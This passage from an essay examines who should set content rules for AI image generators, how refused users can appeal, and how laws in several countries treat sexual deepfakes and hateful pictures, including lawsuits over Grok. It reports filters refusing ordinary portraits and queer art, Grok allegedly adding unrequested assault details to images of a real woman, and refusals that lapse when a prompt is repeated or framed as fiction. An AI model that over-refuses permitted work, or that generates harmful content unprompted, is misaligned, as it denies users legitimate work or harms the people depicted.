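A company therefore can't just paste a community's rules into a detector's instructions. Breaking the rules into questions, such as whether an adult looks like a child, worked much better for dwarfism. For blindness, even the best result was only slightly better than copying the label of the most similar picture, and far below the roughly 0.9 that specialised detectors reach on general harms. The newest model tested, GPT-5, is now more than a year old, so current models may do better.

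Changes to the rules are another difficulty. When Xu and colleagues removed one fault from the guidelines, their further-trained models' scores on the remaining faults changed by 16% to 23% on average. A community that revised its guidelines might have to wait for the company to retrain its detector.

The labels also depended on fewer people than the phrase "community-specific" suggests. In a trial on 100 pictures, the experts agreed almost perfectly about dwarfism (0.97, where 1 is perfect) but less well about blindness (0.65). After that, one expert labelled each picture. The researchers asked community members only to check the guidelines, because looking at hundreds of degrading pictures can be distressing. In the PLACES project, about 39% of the students in Punjab used the counselling offered. Asking affected people to set the standard can therefore hurt the people the standard is meant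 to protect, so companies should at least pay them properly and let them stop.

### Five ways to set the rules

A single global rule is the easiest to publish and treats users everywhere the same, but nobody elected the people who write it. Joanne Jang of OpenAI argued that AI lab employees shouldn't decide what others may create. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* that Altman used similar reasoning to defend OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults. But when a company relaxes a rule, unelected people are still choosing for everyone its pictures affect.

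Staff can also write their own discomfort into a global rule without noticing. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes an audit of 161 prompts in which at least one model restricted portraits of an obese person, a person with severe acne and a person covered with tattoos, but none restricted a portrait of an aggressive person. Global rules also do not always apply equally. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that image generators blocked prompts about politics in countries such as China and Russia far more often than equivalent prompts about Western countries.

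Regional rules could draw on the kind of knowledge the students in Ghana and India supplied. But a region's rulers often have the most power to define its values, and a government could call mockery of its leader or a picture of two men kissing an affront to local culture. Regions also contain minorities. One student in Karnataka complained that a prompt for an Indian bride produced only North Indian weddings, and others complained that prompts about religious Indians produced only Hindus. A company can reduce the risk of censorship by using local advice to draw things correctly and requiring much stronger reasons before using it to refuse a picture.

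Developers could also let the people portrayed shape the rules. They often notice what outsiders miss, but those who object may not speak for the rest. Under Xu and colleagues' guidelines, it is a fault to show people with dwarfism as fantasy characters. That makes sense when the prompt describes an ordinary commuter, but an actor with dwarfism who plays a wizard might want a poster of himself in costume. If the company applied the guideline as a ban, he couldn't use its tool to make one.

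Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, a study of 13 queer artists who used DALL-E 3 in 2024. One artist asked for images of "intimacy" 24 times, and the moderation system refused five of the requests. The artist laid the results over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest, leaving gaps for the refusals. A filter that treats sexuality as risky can suppress art by people a company might hope to protect from abuse. Thirteen artists don't represent all queer people, though, and others might welcome a stricter filter. A company that consults a community should therefore include artists and dissenters as well as advocacy groups, and publish their disagreements.

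User settings avoid the need for one standard for everyone. An adult who likes horror could allow gore, and someone who finds it upsetting could block it. OpenAI already varies its rules by age. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reports that the company tries to enrol young users in this mode automatically. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would treat people as under 18 if it couldn't confirm their age, so some adults will have to prove theirs. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) describes repeated delays to ChatGPT's planned adult mode, which would give adults more freedom but had no launch date in September.

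Letting users set their own filters works much better for offence than for harm, because the person who changes the setting is usually the first to see the picture. It doesn't protect a woman whose colleague turns off the filter and uploads her photograph. Bigots would also choose the most permissive setting.

Finally, a company could let users make any lawful image. In a democracy, legislators, whom voters can remove, would then set the limits, and staff could not impose their own tastes. But lawful images can still do harm, and a legislature may take years to respond to a new model capability. This policy also would not stop models from adding blindfolds to blind people when no user asked for them, so the company would still have to decide what its model draws by default.

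These options can be combined, because different people have the best claim to decide different questions. Blind people know best how someone holds a cane, so a company should give their advice great weight when it corrects its model, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to stop a blind comedian from joking about canes. Adults can decide how much gore they want to see, but a user's settings shouldn't determine whether they may digitally undress a stranger in a photograph. The hardest cases are hateful pictures of groups, because people disagree about what harm is. A company has to make a judgement about these pictures, but it can publish its reasons and the objections it rejected.

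### What a refused user can find out

Users need to know why a request was refused before they can challenge the decision. OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* gives only general reasons, such as breaking the company's policies or trying to get around them, and invites people to contact support. OpenAI's interface for software developers can be more specific. In the forum thread *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a user describes asking for an artistic picture of a woman wrapped in transparent plastic. The refusal gave the category "sexual" and a reference number to quote to support. But the user couldn't find a contact form, and OpenAI's support bot replied that there was no formal appeal through that interface. Other users suggested asking the bot for a human or sending an email. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a company can give a reason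 for a refusal without offering a usable way to dispute it.

Smaller companies vary in how much they explain rejections. niji・journey's *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?* lists common causes and sends some users to a help channel. One cause, easily fixed once users know about it, is listing clothes among the things to leave out of the picture. AI Studios tells users that it won't give specific reasons. Midjourney warns that its published list of rules isn't exhaustive, so a user can read all of it and still not know why a prompt failed. In its guidelines, Midjourney promises to take feedback seriously but doesn't describe an appeal.

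OpenAI has an appeals process, but it seems designed for decisions other than refusing a prompt. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the actions the company may take against users, including closing accounts, sending warnings and preventing people from sharing content. Refusing a prompt isn't on the list. The May 2026 version let people appeal by email, and OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, updated in July, directs them to a form. OpenAI aims to finish reviewing British users' appeals and complaints within ten business days. According to its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, a person reviews appeals from users whose accounts it has closed. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* promises a complaints process for "certain moderation decisions" but doesn't specify which.

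Social media users in the European Union can also take a dispute to someone outside the company for a second opinion. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible for review. The centre's decisions don't bind the platforms.

A full appeal for every refused picture would be hard to justify. At about 3 billion images a week, even one appeal per million would leave OpenAI's staff with around 3,000 to review each week. Most users would rather reword the prompt than wait ten days for a picture, and rewording often works. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* found that some refusals by the AI models it tested disappeared when the same request was repeated, while others disappeared only after the prompt stated that the content was fictional. This is convenient for users, but a refusal that disappears on the second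 attempt is hard to defend as a considered judgement about harm.

A cheaper remedy would be to tell users which rule they had supposedly broken, let them mark the refusal as a mistake, and have outsiders review a random sample. These reviewers could find out whether a filter often blocks pictures of queer couples or tattooed people, which no individual user could show. Artists and journalists who need a particular picture, and anyone whose account is at risk, could have access to a human reviewer.

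People harmed by a picture also need a way to complain, and they may not have an account. Evidence about OpenAI's reporting form is discouraging, though it comes from text conversations. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful replies about suicide and eating disorders. Nearly all the reports went unanswered, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

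## Where has the law drawn the line?

A woman who reports a picture to a company and gets no answer may still be able to go to the police or to court. Her chances depend on the country, what the picture shows, and what the person or company she blames did. Some laws punish people for making a picture, while others apply only to people who share it, websites that leave it up, or companies that supply the tool.

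| Forbidden act | Law | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making | England and Wales, Sexual Offences Act, section 66E | Realistic image of an adult in an intimate state, made without consent | In force since February 2026 |
| Sharing | Canada, Criminal Code, section 162.1 | Nude, nearly nude or sexual image that people are likely to mistake for a recording | In force since 18 July 2026 |
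| Sharing | United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Nude or sexual image that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one | In force since May 2025 |
| Failing to remove | United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours after a valid request | In force since May 2026 |
| Failing to remove | United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | Proportionate steps against illegal images, and swift removal | In force since March 2025 |
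| Supplying the tool | European Union, amendment to the AI Act | AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent | Negotiators agreed it in May 2026, with 2 December as the start date |

### Making a picture

According to JURIST, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent became a crime in England and Wales in February 2026, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 applies if someone intentionally creates an image that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, the adult doesn't consent, and the maker doesn't reasonably believe that they do. Section 66F covers people who ask others for such an image.

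An intimate state includes sexual acts, using the toilet, and genitals, buttocks or breasts that are visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. The definition doesn't mention bikinis, so a court may have to decide whether a particular bikini counts.

Parliament has in effect decided that a sexual deepfake is unacceptable even if it stays private. To prove the offence, prosecutors do not have to show who leaked a picture, but they will rarely learn of one that never leaves someone's laptop. The law also makes one decision easy for developers, because a user in England who asks for a realistic nude of an unwilling colleague is asking for help with a crime.

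Canada's new law and the American federal one don't punish an adult for privately making a fake nude of another adult.

### Sharing it: Canada's Bill C-16

Since 2014, it has been a crime in Canada to share an intimate image without the consent of the person in it. But the law defined such an image as a recording of a real person who could reasonably expect privacy at the time. A deepfake isn't a recording, so the offence didn't apply. According to openparliament.ca, Canada's justice minister told Parliament that judges had recognised the harm in such cases but had no power to rewrite the offence.

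The government introduced Bill C-16 in December 2025 to close the gap. Its first version covered fakes that showed an identifiable person nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. Then the Grok pictures spread, and experts warned that the bill would probably miss many of them, such as edits that put women in see-through bikinis.

Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes* reports that the House of Commons justice committee responded by adopting an amendment from the Conservative MP Andrew Lawton that added "nearly nude" images. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the phrase was too vague. The committee also added an explicit reference to AI software, but rejected wording from Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party that would have included women and children in sexualised or humiliating contexts, for example in transparent swimwear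 or covered in blood or bruises.

The House of Commons of Canada passed *Bill C-16* (2026) on 11 June 2026 with the "nearly nude" wording intact. It became law a week later, and most of it took effect on 18 July, according to Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026). The law raised the maximum sentence for sharing an intimate image from five years to ten and made it a crime to threaten to share one.

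Under section 162.1 of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), a prosecutor in a deepfake case has to prove that:

- the accused knowingly shared, sold, advertised or made available the image
- it shows an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity
- people are likely to mistake it for a visual recording of that person
- the person didn't consent, and the accused knew this or was reckless about it.

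The table applies this wording to edits of a clothed adult's photograph. No court has ruled on these examples, and separate laws protect children.

| Edit | Nearly nude or sexual? | Likely to pass for a recording? | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See-through bikini | Yes | Yes, if well made | Probably |
| Ordinary bikini | Unclear | Yes, if well made | A court would have to decide |
| Bruises added, clothes kept | No | Yes, if well made | No |
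| Hijab removed, other clothes kept | No | Yes, if well made | No |
| Person turned into an orc | No | No | No |
| Nude in an obviously fantastical setting | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

A witness from the National Association of Women and the Law told a Canadian House of Commons committee that abusers could exploit the realism test. A sexual deepfake set in a bedroom would be a crime, but the same deepfake with an under-the-sea background might not be. The test also leaves some doubt about Grok's public replies, because the request was usually visible just above the picture. Under the section, the test is whether people are likely to mistake "the depiction" for a recording. This wording suggests that a realistic picture counts even if the caption reveals that it is fake, but a defence lawyer could argue otherwise.

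The evidence that pictures can hurt people without fooling anyone counts against a realism test. The test's main advantage is that it protects satire. A drawing of a naked prime minister as the emperor with no clothes is plainly not a photograph, so the cartoonist is not liable under the test.

A photorealistic version would be riskier. *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (2026), a Canadian privacy lawyer's analysis of the original bill, argues that courts might strike down the definition because it could catch political satire. Under the Canadian constitution, a limit on expression must serve an important aim and go no further than is reasonably necessary. The offence has a defence for sharing that "serves the public good", but the lawyer doubts that it is broad enough to protect satire. The accused person's motives are irrelevant to the defence, so a satirist couldn't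 rely on good intentions. Parliament then made the problem somewhat worse by adding "nearly nude" to the definition, which could cover a realistic picture of a minister in his underwear.

Gazan's wording would have covered the bruises. But "humiliating" also describes much political comedy, and it is a vague word for an offence that carries a ten-year sentence. A company can more easily adopt a broad rule, because a wrongly refused user loses a picture rather than their liberty. Broad terms also suit policy documents. In its guidance, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) prefers "intimate" to "sexually explicit" because "intimate" can include clothed sexual acts and other degrading or violent depictions.

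Bill C-16 may also cover some of the pictures showing bruises, through its changes to harassment law. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the victim feared for her safety, only that a reasonable person in her circumstances would. This could help the woman whose stalker adds his red car to her photograph, since her circumstances include the night he followed her home. One insulting edit would rarely be enough, though, because harassment usually requires repeated or threatening conduct.

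The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is narrower, makes it a federal crime to publish a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic one. A picture of an adult must show sexual conduct or uncovered intimate parts, so one of someone in an ordinary bikini doesn't count. The publisher must also intend harm or cause it, and psychological harm is enough. The Act excludes pictures that are a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child.

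### Leaving it online

Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required websites that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. The sites must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline.

Civil liberties groups object that the Act encourages websites to delete pictures before checking whether they are unlawful. It protects a site that removes a lawful picture in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest the removal. A politician could therefore try to use the Act to remove embarrassing but lawful material. For most private victims, fast removal is worth these risks, because the picture does its damage within hours.

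Canada's justice committee voted for a 48-hour deadline as well, although a government expert told MPs it was unclear whether the deadline would speed up or slow down removal. Section 162.1 contains no such deadline. CP24's *Ontario tables law to more quickly deal with intimate image abuse* (2026) describes an Ontario government bill, introduced on 16 November, that would give victims a new legal route to have intimate images deleted.

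Britain regulates a website's systems rather than its decisions about individual posts. Under the Online Safety Act, social networks must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to stop users encountering the worst kinds, including intimate image abuse, and swiftly remove any illegal content they know about. The regulator, Ofcom (2026), says that it is "not a censor" and doesn't order companies to take down particular posts. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

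Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. At the last update, on 14 October, the investigation was still open and Ofcom hadn't announced even a provisional finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that some accounts whose owners hadn't proved they were adults could still access pornography under certain conditions. X fixed the problem, which wasn't directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without ruling on it, to concentrate on illegal content.

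Nine months is a long time for someone whose picture is still online, but the threat of a fine may already have had some effect. X restricted Grok two days after the investigation began, though it was also under pressure from several other governments. In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

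The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, explains that it rests on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, and it required X to submit a special risk report. It also widened its 2023 investigation of X's recommendation systems. X can offer commitments to settle the case. Articles 34 and 35 cover more than nudity, since a large number of humiliating pictures could be a systemic risk even if each one is lawful.

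### Supplying the tool

The Online Safety Act plainly applies to X, which is a social network, but xAI supplies a chatbot, and on 3 February 2026 Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornography. Ofcom can therefore ask why a picture of an MP in a bikini spread on X, but it may have no power over a general-purpose tool that makes the same picture for one user to send by email.

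The British government announced in January that it also planned to ban nudification apps. An app advertised as a way to undress classmates is easy to define, but a general image editor is harder because the same model can undress a stranger, help a swimwear designer or restore a damaged painting of Venus.

The European Union tried to cover both kinds of tool when it revised its AI Act. In May 2026, negotiators for its member states and parliament agreed to prohibit AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The agreed ban also covers companies that put a system on the market without reasonable safeguards against such images. The agreement gave companies until 2 December to comply. Much will depend on what counts as reasonable, since no company's filters catch everything. A rule about safeguards suits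 general-purpose tools better than a rule about purpose, because xAI could argue that Grok's purpose was to answer questions.

Privacy law already applies to suppliers in some countries. In June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law, which generally requires companies to have consent to use personal information and to use it only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The case concerned sexually explicit deepfakes, but a photograph of someone's face is personal information whatever they are wearing. The law might therefore also protect a woman whose hijab Grok removed, even though section 162.1 doesn't. Enforcement is weak, because the commissioner can recommend changes and go to court but can't impose a fine under that law.

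Dutch judges have acted more directly. In March, an Amsterdam court barred Grok from producing such images in the Netherlands, as JURIST reports.

### Who pays for the damage?

Victims who sue have tried several theories, partly because legislators wrote few of the existing laws with image generators in mind.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint treats Grok as a defective product. In American law, a design is typically defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable danger with a reasonable alternative. Her lawyers can point to ChatGPT and Gemini, which refused nearly the same requests that Grok accepted from Reuters' reporters. The companies can reply that software is a service, or that a picture is speech. A federal judge in Florida rejected similar arguments at an early stage of a 2025 case about the chatbot company Character.AI, but other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

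The theory is harder to apply to open-weight models. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports on a suit against Musk's AI company and Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion. New plaintiffs joined the suit in July, alleging that people had used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. A company that has released its model can't add a filter to every downloaded copy, so a defective-design claim would have to focus on how the company trained the model or why it released it.

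Jess Asato's claim in London relies on misuse of private information and data protection law. For misuse of private information, English courts decide whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weigh it against other people's freedom of expression. xAI could argue that an invented body reveals nothing private about her, but judges could reject that argument because English courts have held that information can be private even if it is false. Asato also argues that xAI was responsible under data protection law for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok.

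Her most useful allegations concern what Grok did unprompted. She says a video Grok generated of her being assaulted contained details no user had requested, such as men pulling up her clothing. Her lawyers say Grok was operating under hidden instructions that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should assume good intent. If she can prove this, xAI will struggle to blame users for everything in the pictures. She wants damages and an order that xAI delete every copy and permanently stop Grok from generating images of her. She also cites section 66E, but users began requesting pictures of her in January, before that offence was in force. xAI hadn't filed a defence when JURIST reported on the claim.

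In her New York suit, Ashley St. Clair argues that Grok is a public nuisance as well as an unsafe product. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road. The theory suits a harm spread over millions of pictures, and it could support a court order to change the tool for everybody. But a private person normally has to show a special injury of her own, and American judges have been wary of extending nuisance to lawful products. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids. xAI responded by suing St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there.

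xAI blames users. X said in January that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

But suing users one at a time can't deal with millions of pictures, and many users are anonymous or have no money. A company can prevent thousands of these injuries by changing one setting, which is a good reason to make it share the cost.

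In the United States, much may depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. It doesn't protect a company for content that it helped to create, so a company whose model made a picture has a weaker defence than a website that hosts a user's photograph. The company can more convincingly blame the user for something the user requested, such as "write this slur on her forehead", than for details that the model made up.

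### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment stops American governments from banning most offensive pictures. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a preacher couldn't recover damages for emotional distress over a parody advertisement in which he described sex with his mother. To win such a case, a public figure must show that the publisher made a false statement of fact and either knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. No reasonable reader would have taken the parody for fact. The governor pictured in traffic-cone handcuffs would lose a similar suit for the same reason.

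Even deliberate lies have some protection under the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. Legislators therefore need to tie a ban on false speech to a specific harm, such as fraud or defamation.

California passed laws against election deepfakes in 2024, after Christopher Kohls published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video that imitated her voice. One law banned certain deceptive election content and required large labels even on parody. In August 2025, a federal judge struck it down for violating the First Amendment. He also blocked a companion law that made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230. Kohls also challenged a similar law in Minnesota, but an appeals court refused to suspend it. The court held that he had no standing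 because his labelled parodies probably didn't break the law. It didn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

Canada has gone further. *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* (Nichols, 2026) describes an election law that exempts parody and satire. The law received royal assent on the same day as Bill C-16 (Governor General of Canada, *Royal Assent Ceremony*, 2026).

American laws against sharing genuine intimate images have fared better in court. The highest courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld them, largely because they protect privacy and restrict little speech of public value. It is less clear whether a law can ban obvious fakes, since they reveal no real private information. This may explain why the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only fakes that people can't distinguish from authentic pictures.

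The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would cover much more than sexual pictures. It would give people, and later their heirs, a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their face and voice. It would also create liability for tools designed mainly to make unauthorised copies. It has exceptions for news, parody and satire, but platforms would have to act on complaints before a court decided whether an exception applied. A senator could therefore get a satirical video removed while it was still topical. The bill still hadn't become law in November 2026, when Senator Ted Cruz objected to it.

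The First Amendment restricts governments and doesn't oblige companies to generate images, so Midjourney can refuse any political cartoon, even one that the Supreme Court would protect.

### One caricature under German law

Germany also protects free expression, but its criminal code restricts some hateful pictures, much as Waldron would. Section 130 punishes people who incite hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or who attack its members' human dignity by insulting or maligning them, in a way that could disturb the public peace.

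A teacher can legally show a caricature of a Chinese immigrant in a history lesson in both Germany and the United States, and a user can legally keep it in a private folder. If the user posts it with a caption saying that these people are back, American law protects the post unless it contains a threat or is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A German prosecutor could argue that the post attacks the dignity of Chinese residents, though a merely unflattering drawing wouldn't be enough.

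German and American law differ most over a picture put through a neighbour's letterbox. Since 2021, section 192a of the German Criminal Code has made it a crime to send a member of certain groups unsolicited material that violates human dignity by insulting or maligning the group. A single delivery can be enough, even if nobody else sees it. An American prosecutor would normally need to prove a threat or a pattern of harassment.

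German law also restricts swastikas and other symbols of banned organisations, with exceptions for art, teaching, research and reporting. In 2007, the Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction of a man who had sold crossed-out swastikas, because their anti-Nazi meaning was obvious. The cartoon of a cleaner sweeping swastikas down a drain should be lawful for the same reason. The law's exceptions closely resemble OpenAI's, but a judge can hear from the person who published a picture, while a filter usually has only the prompt.

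Britain uses its online safety regulator, Ofcom, as well as the police. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly. X also agreed to supply quarterly performance figures for a year and to block British access to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations, according to Ofcom. These promises concern illegal content, so they don't cover a picture that is racist by ordinary standards but legal.

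### What remains lawful

In all of these countries, the novelist can publish a cover showing dead villagers under an invented fascist banner. Germany does punish people for distributing pictures that glorify or trivialise cruel violence, but a war novel's cover would rarely do either. Religious satire and tasteless jokes about politicians are also lawful in most cases. Developers who refuse such pictures are applying their own standards, and they shouldn't describe those standards as legal requirements.

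The law leaves stereotypes almost entirely to developers. If an image generator draws every doctor as a white man and every cleaner as a Black woman, it defames no identifiable person and usually incites nobody. Discrimination law applies when an employer rejects a Black applicant for a medical job, but not when a picture makes the employer slightly more likely to do so. It would also be hard to find grounds to sue over an image that gives a blind commuter a blindfold, especially if the commuter is fictional.

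There are a few exceptions for particular uses. Since 2019, Britain's advertising code has banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or "serious or widespread offence". An agency that generates a picture of a mother cleaning while her family makes a mess could have its advertisement banned, but the company that supplied the model wouldn't have broken the code. The same picture would be lawful in a children's book, and only the author, publisher or developer could decide to change it.
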